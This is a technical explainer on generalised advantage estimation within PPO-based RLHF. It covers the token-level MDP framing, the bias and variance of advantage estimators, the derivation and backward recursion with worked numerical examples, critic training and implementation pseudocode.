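# Generalised advantage estimation and the bias-variance trade-off in reinforcement learning from human feedback

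## How does writing text token by token become a reinforcement learning problem?

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is a reinforcement learning method for estimating how much better or worse an action was than the average action in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule rates the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded good scores more likely. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) named and analysed the method, and used it to teach simulated robots to run and to stand up from the floor. The paper acknowledges that the formula is older.

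Developers of large language models later adopted GAE, usually as one component of a larger algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In training, the whole response usually gets a single score at the end. A chat answer may run to a few hundred tokens, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000. Some of those tokens improve the response and others make it worse, but a single score doesn't distinguish them. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. GAE addresses it with a second network, the value model or critic, which predicts the score an unfinished response will get. GAE has two settings. Gamma determines how quickly a reward shrinks with delay, and lambda determines how heavily the estimate relies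 on the critic.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise the score. The language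 model is called the "policy" because it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

The way developers fit a reward model has a consequence for everything that follows. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the reward model $r$ on pairs of summaries of the same post $x$, minimising

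$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Add 5 to every score and the loss stays the same, so the scale has no natural zero, and Stiennon and colleagues set one by hand, shifting the scores until human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A raw score of 2 therefore means little until one knows what a typical response to that prompt would have got. The recipe worked, at any rate. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

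Training with verifiable rewards keeps the last step but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known solution and running unit tests on generated code. Lambert points out in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, that only the source of the reward changes, not the algorithms. A reward model is a learned stand-in for human judgement, and a policy can drift towards responses that score well without being good. A correctness check leaves less room for that, but it tends to return only 0 or 1, which makes for noisier training signals than a graded score. Most of the recent experiments on gamma and lambda used verifiable rewards, so their findings may not carry over to preference scores.

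### Tokens as actions

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. Text generation fits this definition as follows.

| Element | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | The prefix: the prompt plus all tokens so far |
| Action $a_t$ | The next token |
| Policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ | The language model's probabilities for the next token, with parameters $\theta$ |
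| Transition | Append the token to the prefix |
| Reward $r_t$ | Zero at every step until the last, then the score |
| Episode | One response, up to the end-of-sequence token or a length limit |

If the prompt is "What is 7 × 8?", the first state is the prompt alone. If the policy then picks the token "56", the next state is always the prompt followed by "56". As Yang and colleagues note, all the randomness in text comes from the policy's choice of tokens. A robot that takes a step, by contrast, may slip, so the same action in the same state can lead to different places. One can also restore any text prefix exactly and sample a new continuation from it, which is seldom possible with a physical robot. The episode ends when the policy emits the end-of-sequence token, and the reward model or checker gives its score only then. Practitioners nearly always set gamma to 1 so that the score counts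 in full for every token, however early.

RLHF usually adds a second ingredient to the reward, a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ from the score of each response $y$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the charge. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and each token can bear its own share:

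$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the score of the response. Averaged over the policy's choices at a prefix, the charge is never negative; its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a single sampled token it can go either way, and a token that the policy now picks less often than the reference model would earns a small bonus. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which they had trained the reward model. With verifiable rewards the second reason weakens, and many developers shrink the charge or drop it, in which case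 the reward is purely terminal.

### The whole response as one action

A coarser description of the same task treats the prompt as the situation, the complete response as a single action and the score as its immediate payoff. Problems of this form are called "contextual bandits", after the one-armed bandits of casinos, where each round ends after one pull and its payoff. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts with a token-level formalism and arrives at the bandit description because the discount is 1 and no score comes before the sequence is complete.

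Standard RLHF mixes the two descriptions. It learns its reward as though the response were one bandit arm, then trains a value function and a policy token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction in *From r to Q*. It is less troubling than it sounds, because with gamma at 1 the rewards of the tokens add up to the reward of the response, so both descriptions have the same objective and the same exact gradient. They differ in how to estimate that gradient from a limited number of samples.

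Lambert illustrates the difference between the whole-response and token-level views with two responses that the reward model scores 3 and 1. On the whole-response view, subtracting the average score of 2 gives every token a weight of +1 in the better response and −1 in the worse one. On the token-level view, a critic makes a prediction at each prefix, so the weights vary within a response, as with 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 in his made-up example. GAE takes the token-level view, but it is no longer the usual choice for language models. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic now dominate, and most of them take their baseline from several responses to the same prompt, though some researchers argue that a critic still helps on long tasks.

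### The policy gradient

Whichever view one takes, the update has the same form. The aim is to maximise $J(\theta)$, the average score of responses that the policy generates. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that average fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} g_t \Psi_t\Big], \qquad \text{where } g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

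We sample responses, and for each token we take the direction $g_t$ that would make that token more likely at its prefix. We multiply $g_t$ by a weight $\Psi_t$ that expresses how well things went, then average the results. A token becomes more likely next time if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The formula comes from differentiating $J$, which is a sum over all possible responses of probability times score. The derivative is a sum of $\nabla p \cdot R$, which we cannot estimate directly by sampling because $\nabla p$ is not a probability distribution. But $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and this substitution makes the sum an average over sampled responses again. The formula has a sum over $t$ because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The derivation never differentiates the score, so a pass-or-fail unit test can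 provide it as well as a neural reward model can.

The simplest choice for $\Psi_t$ is the total reward of the response. Better choices need four definitions. The **return** from token $t$ is the sum of rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The **value** of a prefix, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t]$, is the average return over all the ways in which the policy might continue. The **Q-value**, $Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t]$, is the same average once the next token is settled. The **advantage** is the difference,

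$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

or how much better the expected return is after this token than it was on average at this prefix.

For text, these definitions simplify because appending a token leads to exactly one new prefix, so $Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Without the drift penalty, and with $\gamma = 1$, the advantage of any token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in expected score from writing it. If half of all continuations would have passed the check before the token and 60% would pass after it, its advantage is 0.1. The true advantages of all the tokens in a response add up to the final score minus the value of the prompt, which is the amount by which the response beat or missed expectations.

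All this presumes that one may subtract $V(s_t)$ from the weight without spoiling the gradient. One may, and the same goes for any baseline $b(s_t)$ that depends on the prefix and not on the token sampled there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

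$$= b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so giving every token the same bonus does not change the expected gradient. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore doesn't affect the expected gradient either. Adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged, though without a baseline the shift has a large effect on the noise. Schulman and colleagues (2015) list six possible choices for $\Psi_t$ and note that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any. The true advantage is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it.

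### Bias and variance

A gradient estimate can be wrong in two ways. Its **variance** measures how much it scatters from one batch of samples to the next, and its **bias** is the gap between its long-run average and the true gradient.

Consider a prefix with only two possible next tokens, A and B, which the policy picks equally often. After A the finished response passes an automatic check 60% of the time, after B 40%; a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. A single parameter $\theta$ shifts probability from B to A, and at even odds $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient is 0.05, a gentle push towards A. Here is what four choices of weight deliver:

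| Weight on the sampled token | Average estimate | Standard deviation, 1 sample | Standard deviation, mean of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return (0 or 1) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| The return minus a baseline of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| A perfect critic's value after the token (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B), minus 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| A faulty critic's value after the token (0.45 for A, 0.55 for B), minus 0.5 | −0.025 | 0 | 0 |

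The baseline halves the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and, as the proof showed, does not change the average. The noise in one sample is still five times the size of the signal. Averaging 100 samples reduces it to half the signal, and averaging 2,400 reduces it to a tenth. The perfect critic removes the noise because it gives the odds after A directly, instead of relying on how one continuation ended. The faulty critic is also free of noise, but it ranks the two tokens the wrong way round. Its estimate is always −0.025, which pushes towards B, and averaging more samples does not correct it.

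By mean squared error, which counts both noise and bias, the faulty critic does better than the return-minus-baseline estimate with up to 10 samples and worse with 11 or more. But even with 10 or fewer, the critic's estimate points the wrong way, so mean squared error makes it look better than it is. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because high variance calls for more data, whereas bias can keep an algorithm from converging at all, or lead it to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

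Collecting more data also takes computation, because the policy has to generate a complete response for each sample. Schulman and colleagues observe that variance increases with the horizon, because the effect of one action is mixed up with the effects of all the others. The return for a token near the start of a long answer also depends on thousands of later choices, most of which had nothing to do with that token. These are reasons to rely partly on a critic, provided that the critic is good enough.

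### Proximal policy optimisation

Generating responses is expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. The policy gradient formula does not allow for this, because after the first step the samples come from an outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps on the same data often lead to destructively large updates. Their remedy, PPO, starts from the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability when the batch was fresh, and maximises the average of

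$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was at sampling, its gradient drops to zero and the push stops; the same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% less likely. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets the full correction. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with rewards from the simulator and neither human preferences nor answer checks, Schulman and colleagues put a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1. PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. It does nothing about the direction, which depends on the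 sign of $\hat{A}_t$, and in PPO that number usually comes from GAE.

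## What does generalised advantage estimation compute?

GAE estimates an advantage for each token in a sampled response by combining the rewards that came after the token with the predictions of the critic, $V$. The 2015 derivation by Schulman and colleagues starts with a one-token lookahead estimate, extends the lookahead to any number of tokens, and then averages the estimates over all lengths.

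### One token ahead

Suppose the policy has just added token $a_t$ to the prefix $s_t$. Before the token, the critic predicted a return of $V(s_t)$. After it, a better-informed guess is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the longer prefix. The difference is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A positive residual means that the expected outcome improved with this token. Nothing follows the last token, so the value after it is 0 by convention, and the last token's residual is the final score minus the critic's last prediction.

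If $V$ were the true value function, the expected residual for a given prefix and token would equal the advantage, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$. In text generation, adding a token to a prefix can produce only one new prefix, so the residual itself would equal the advantage exactly.

A real critic makes errors in both $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1})$. An error in $V(s_t)$ does not bias the expected gradient, because $V(s_t)$ is a baseline that does not depend on the token sampled at $s_t$. An error in $V(s_{t+1})$ can bias it, because the error can differ between candidate tokens, as the faulty critic's did in the earlier two-token example.

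### Several tokens ahead

To rely less on the prediction for the very next prefix, add the next residual, discounted by one step:

$$\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} = \big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \gamma\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

$$= -V(s_t) + r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V(s_{t+2}).$$

The two terms in $V(s_{t+1})$ cancel. The same thing happens with every further residual, so the sum telescopes, and for $k$ steps it comes to

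$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - V(s_t), \qquad \text{where } G_t^{(k)} = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}).$$

The $k$-step estimator $\hat{A}_t^{(k)}$ is thus the $k$-step return $G_t^{(k)}$ minus the baseline $V(s_t)$. The return consists of $k$ observed rewards and a single prediction in place of all later rewards. Using this prediction is called "bootstrapping". Once $k$ covers the rest of the response, nothing remains to predict, and the estimator becomes the Monte Carlo estimate $G_t - V(s_t)$, where $G_t$ is the observed return.

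A larger $k$ usually means more noise, because the sum depends on more of the policy's random choices. Schulman and colleagues point out that it also generally means less bias, because the factor $\gamma^k$ shrinks the weight of the critic's prediction. When $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for text, the prediction keeps its full weight until the response ends. Before that point, a larger $k$ reduces the bias only if the critic is more accurate for later prefixes.

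### The weighted average

GAE avoids committing to one $k$. It averages all the $k$-step estimators, with weights that fall by a factor of lambda at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{k \ge 1} w_k\,\hat{A}_t^{(k)}, \qquad \text{where } w_k = (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1}.$$

The factor $1-\lambda$ makes the weights add up to 1. To simplify the sum, count how often each residual occurs. The residual $\delta_{t+l}$ is part of every estimator that looks more than $l$ steps ahead, and the weights of those estimators add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Each residual also carries its discount $\gamma^l$, so

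$$\hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the token's own residual. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum telescopes to the Monte Carlo estimate. All residuals after the response's last token are 0, so the infinite sum stops there. Estimators that would extend past the last token all equal the Monte Carlo estimate, so their weights add to its weight.

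One could also use a single $k$ instead of averaging. Daley, White and Machado (2024) proved in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* that averaging gives lower variance than using the single $k$ that looks equally far ahead on average. Their proof assumes that all residuals have the same variance and the same correlation with one another, and that this correlation is not perfect. At gamma 1, the matching $k$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20 steps for a lambda of 0.95. If the residuals are uncorrelated, each has variance 1 and the episode is very long, the 20-step estimate has a variance of 20, while the average has a variance of $1/(1-0.95^2)$, or about 10.3.

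Daley and colleagues also ran PPO on three simulated robots, with rewards from the simulator and 100 runs per setting. In seven of nine comparisons, PPO learned from significantly fewer samples with GAE than with the matching single-$k$ estimator. They do not claim that lower variance explains the whole gain, or that exponentially falling weights are the best choice. Those weights came into use because they allow an update after every step with little computation. Daley and colleagues suspect that weights that fall faster at first and more slowly later would do better.

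### The backward recursion

Nobody computes the sum separately for each token. Take out its first term, and what remains is the next token's advantage multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

A program therefore starts at the last token, where the advantage equals the residual, and works back to the first with one multiplication and one addition per token. The sample code in Lambert's textbook does this, and resets the running total wherever a response ends so that several responses can share one row of data without affecting each other's advantages.

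The residuals also simplify when the only reward comes at the end and gamma is 1. Every residual before the last is then the change in the critic's prediction, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the last is the score minus the final prediction. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a language model, writes out this case.

### A four-token response

Suppose the policy writes four tokens, an automatic check passes the result and the score is 1. Gamma is 1 and there is no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Just before each of the four tokens the critic predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. For a lambda of 0.95 the recursion runs from the end:

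$$\hat{A}_4 = 0.2, \qquad \hat{A}_3 = 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.59,$$

$$\hat{A}_2 = -0.2 + 0.95 \times 0.59 = 0.3605, \qquad \hat{A}_1 = 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.3605 \approx 0.442.$$

| Token | Prediction before it | TD residual, which is also the advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.442 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.361 | 0.4 |
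| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.590 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.2 |

Training makes the second token less likely at lambda 0, where its advantage is −0.2, and more likely at lambda 1, where its advantage is 0.4. The sign of the advantage changes at a lambda of about 0.41.

The right direction for the update depends on whether the critic is accurate. If 0.6 and 0.4 are the true chances of passing, the token was a mistake from which this response happened to recover. Lambda 1 would still give the correct advantage on average. Of 100 continuations after this token, 40 would pass, with an advantage of 0.4 each, and 60 would fail, with an advantage of −0.6 each, which averages to −0.2, the same as the residual. But the response in the table is one of the 40, and an update based on it alone would make the token more likely. If instead the critic underrates the prefix after the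 second token, and the true chance there is 0.7, the token has a true advantage of 0.1. Lambda 0 would then penalise the token every time the policy writes it, for as long as the critic's error lasts.

When lambda is 0.95, the advantages are close to those at lambda 1 because the response is so short. For the first token, the one-, two- and three-step estimators have weights of 5%, 4.75% and about 4.5%, and the Monte Carlo estimate has the remaining 85.7%.

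### Earlier versions of the formula

Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to two earlier works, Kimura and Kobayashi's *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces* (1998) and Wawrzyński's *Real-time reinforcement learning by sequential Actor–Critics and experience replay* (2009). Their claimed contribution is a more general analysis, which also covers updates on whole batches of episodes.

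An eligibility trace is a running record of how much each past action should share in whatever happens next. GAE looks forward from a token and collects the residuals that follow. With a trace, the algorithm waits for a residual and passes it back to the tokens that came before. Writing $g_t$ for the direction that makes token $t$ more likely, as in the policy gradient, the two procedures give the same total:

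$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, g_t = \sum_t \delta_t\, e_t, \qquad \text{where } e_t = g_t + \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}.$$

*GRPO-λ* (2025), which adapts GAE to training without a critic, states this identity as a theorem. In the four-token example with lambda at 0.95, the third residual, 0.4, is added in full to the advantage of token 3, multiplied by 0.95 for token 2 and by 0.9025 for token 1. A robot can apply such updates while it is still moving, whereas the backward recursion can't start until the episode or batch ends.

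In a journal version of their paper, Kimura and Kobayashi (2000) explain that the trace lets the policy follow the gradient of the actual return instead of the return that the critic predicts. In their simulations, which included pole balancing, the policy became fairly good even with a critic too inaccurate for conventional methods of the time, and an accurate critic made learning much faster. Wawrzyński modified such algorithms to reuse old experience, and a simulated walking robot, Half-Cheetah, learned its task in four hours of simulated time.

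### When an estimate adds no bias

Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted sum of rewards as the real objective, and use gamma as a device for reducing variance. A gamma below 1 therefore changes the target. In place of the true gradient, the algorithm estimates a discounted one, built from the advantages $A^{\pi,\gamma}$ of the discounted return. They call an estimator "gamma-just" if it adds no further bias on top of that:

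$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_t\, g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi,\gamma}(s_t,a_t)\, g_t\big].$$

The condition concerns the gradient, so the estimate may be wrong as long as its errors cancel in the gradient. Schulman and colleagues prove that an estimator is gamma-just if it has the form $Q_t - b_t$, where $Q_t$ equals the discounted Q-value on average and $b_t$ depends only on what happened before the action. $b_t$ drops out of the gradient for the same reason any baseline does. Averaging $Q_t$ over everything that happens after the action gives the discounted Q-value, which produces the same gradient as the advantage.

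When lambda is 1, GAE has this form, with the observed return as $Q_t$ and the critic's prediction as $b_t$. It is gamma-just however inaccurate the critic is. When lambda is below 1, $Q_t$ also includes the critic's predictions for later prefixes, and errors in those predictions can bias the gradient. The amount of bias depends on the size and pattern of the errors.

If the critic is perfect, lambda adds no bias at any setting. The residual of each later token is then that token's own advantage plus, in settings such as robotics, some noise from the environment. Averaged over the policy's choices at any prefix, advantages come to zero, so

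$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t\big] = 0 \qquad \text{for } l \ge 1.$$

With a perfect critic, the later terms in the GAE sum add noise to the advantage estimate without changing its average, so one would set lambda to 0 to remove them.

Unlike lambda, gamma introduces bias that even a perfect critic cannot remove. Suppose one token leads to a pass 50% of the time, with the score arriving 10 tokens later, and another leads to a pass 60% of the time, with the score arriving 100 tokens later. At a gamma of 0.99, their exact discounted values are $0.5 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.45$ and $0.6 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.22$. Training therefore favours the token that leads to a pass less often, and more data or a better critic would only make it do so more consistently. Schulman and colleagues found that the best lambda in their experiments was much lower than the best gamma. They think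 this is probably because lambda causes far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate.

When GAE uses a learned critic, lambda = 1 is the only setting at which the critic's errors cannot bias the gradient. *GRPO-λ* describes the reverse of this trade-off, with variance falling and bias rising as lambda approaches 1, which is incorrect for GAE with a learned critic.

### The critic as a source of early rewards

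There is another way to read the formula, which explains why a critic helps when rewards come late. Reward shaping means adding artificial rewards to a task to make it easier to learn. One safe way to do so is to choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace each reward by

$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The added terms telescope, so the discounted return from $s_t$ changes only by $-\Phi(s_t)$. That shift is the same for every action at $s_t$, so the discounted advantages don't change.

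If $\Phi$ is the critic $V$, the shaped reward is the TD residual. GAE is then the sum of shaped rewards under a steeper discount, $\gamma\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$. In the four-token example, the original rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the shaped rewards are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The shaped rewards add up to 0.5, which is the score minus the critic's prediction for the prompt, and they are spread over all four tokens instead of coming only at the last one.

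Schulman and colleagues describe the delay between actions and rewards with a "response function",

$$\chi(l; s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t,a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l}\mid s_t].$$

The response function measures how much the choice of $a_t$ changes the expected reward $l$ steps later. Adding up these effects, each discounted by $\gamma^l$, gives the advantage. For example, suppose a token raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 60%, with exactly 300 more tokens to come and a score only at the end. Its response function is 0 for $l$ from 0 to 299 and 0.1 at $l = 300$. After shaping with a perfect critic, it is 0.1 at $l = 0$ and 0 from then on. An imperfect critic should bring part of the effect forward.

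A steep discount makes sense after such a transformation. If most of a token's effect now shows up within a few steps, later residuals are mostly noise, and discounting by $\gamma\lambda$ reduces their weight. Schulman and colleagues estimate that terms hardly count beyond about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps, which is 20 tokens when $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The advantage estimate largely misses any part of the effect that the critic doesn't bring forward into that range.

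### Training the critic

The critic learns by regression. For each prefix in the batch, the algorithm computes a target and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target. The simplest target is the observed return $G_t$. The alternative is the lambda-return, which averages returns that bootstrap after one step, two steps and so on, with the same weights as GAE:

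$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\big(G_t^{(1)} + \lambda G_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 G_t^{(3)} + \dots\big) = V(s_t) + \hat{A}_t^{\text{GAE}}.$$

The last equality holds because each $k$-step advantage estimator is the corresponding return minus $V(s_t)$. In code, the target can be computed by adding $V(s_t)$ to the advantage estimate, as Lambert's sample implementation does. The program then treats the target as a fixed number, although it depends on the critic's own predictions.

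| Prefix before token | Current prediction | Target at λ = 0 | Target at λ = 0.95 | Target at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.961 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.990 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

When lambda is 1, the critic's target for every prefix is the final score. When lambda is 0, only the last prefix has that target, and the target for each earlier prefix is the critic's current prediction for the next one. The final score then affects earlier predictions only through later ones, over many rounds of training, which is why Daley and colleagues describe one-step bootstrapping as slow. Schulman and colleagues used the observed discounted return as the target and noticed no difference in performance when they tried the lambda-return.

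The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues computed the advantages before updating the critic on the current batch. In the extreme case, if the critic had already memorised the batch, every residual and every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. They also limited how far the critic could move in one update, to keep it from overfitting to the latest data. They left open whether squared error is the right measure for training a critic, because the critic's purpose is to make the policy gradient accurate.

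### Results on simulated robots

Schulman and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated control tasks, where a formula calculated the rewards from the simulated physics. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO.

| Task | Runs per setting | Best gamma | Best lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 21 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Walking on two legs | 9 | 0.99 to 0.995 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
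| Walking on four legs | 5 | 0.995 (the only value tried) | 0.96 |
| Standing up from the floor | 5 | 0.995 (the only value tried) | 0.96 and 1 about equal |

The two-legged robot had 10 motors, and its policy network chose their torques directly 100 times per simulated second. After 1,000 rounds of training, equivalent to 5.8 days of real time, the robot had a fast, stable gait. Intermediate values of lambda usually worked best, and Schulman and colleagues report that the bias at lambda 0 was too large for good performance. In the standing task, using a critic always helped, but bootstrapping from it gained little. Lambda 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, did about as well as lambda 0.96.

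These tasks differ from text in when the rewards arrive. The walking robots received a reward at every time step, mainly for forward speed, with deductions for effort and hard impacts and a small bonus for staying upright. At a gamma of 0.995 and a lambda of 0.96, GAE's range is about 22 steps, which is less than a quarter of a second but includes a reward at each step. When a text response receives a single score at the end, a window of 22 tokens contains no score unless it reaches the end of the response.

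In later experiments, the best lambda depended on the task and on the stage of training. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained a simulated walker from varied starting positions, some flat on the ground, again with simulator rewards. A lambda of 0.97 gave the fastest early progress, but larger values did better in the end, and a lambda of 1 also finished well. Their explanation is that a poor policy benefits from any low-variance gradient that points in roughly the right direction, while a good one needs an unbiased gradient to improve further. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison on simulated control tasks, recommended GAE with a lambda of 0.9, which performed well on every task tested.

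Even lower values of lambda worked best in an experiment further from robotics. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) trained policies to draw samples from a given probability distribution, a task that involves no human preferences or answer checks. On Hypergrid, a synthetic benchmark, results were stable for lambdas from 0.5 to 0.8, with the best median at 0.7, and were clearly worse at 0.9. The range that worked for walking robots in 2015 is therefore weak evidence about which lambdas will work for a language model.

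## How is the estimate made inside an RLHF training run?

GAE takes about ten lines of code. The rest of an RLHF program prepares its inputs (a reward for every token and a prediction for every prefix) and uses the resulting advantages to update two networks. Lambert warns in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on implementation, that the hardest bugs are mistakes in the surrounding code rather than in the mathematics. These mistakes let training run normally while the model learns the wrong thing.

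### One PPO update

A standard run keeps four models in memory. The policy and the critic learn, while the reference model and the reward model stay fixed. For models of 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, Lambert puts the weights at about 14 gigabytes per model, or 56 in total, before counting what training itself needs. One update looks like this:

```
responses = sample from the policy, one per prompt
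old_logp  = log-probability of each token under the policy
ref_logp  = log-probability of each token under the reference model
value     = critic's prediction for each prefix
score     = reward model's output for each finished response

for each response:
    reward[t]     = -beta * (old_logp[t] - ref_logp[t])   # every token
    reward[last] += score
    adv, next_value = 0, 0
    for t from last down to first:
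        delta      = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
        adv        = delta + gamma * lambda * adv
        A[t]       = adv
        target[t]  = adv + value[t]
        next_value = value[t]

A = (A - mean(A)) / std(A)          # over all response tokens in the batch

repeat K times, in minibatches:
    update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using A
    update the critic to reduce (prediction - target)^2
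```

The critic needs only one pass per response, because a transformer produces an output at every position based on the tokens up to that position, which gives a prediction for every prefix. The program stores these predictions and the log-probabilities and keeps them fixed for the rest of the update. The critic can therefore learn from a batch without distorting that batch's advantages, a danger Schulman and colleagues pointed out in 2015. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to a current training library, the critic even updates before the policy.

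At each gradient step, the program recomputes the policy's log-probabilities and the critic's predictions. PPO's ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect until the policy has changed. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and made one pass through them, while Stiennon and colleagues made four passes through each batch.

The program must compute the critic's targets before it normalises the advantages. Each target is an advantage plus the stored prediction, so normalising the advantages first would leave the targets in different units from the score, and the critic would learn to predict the wrong quantity.

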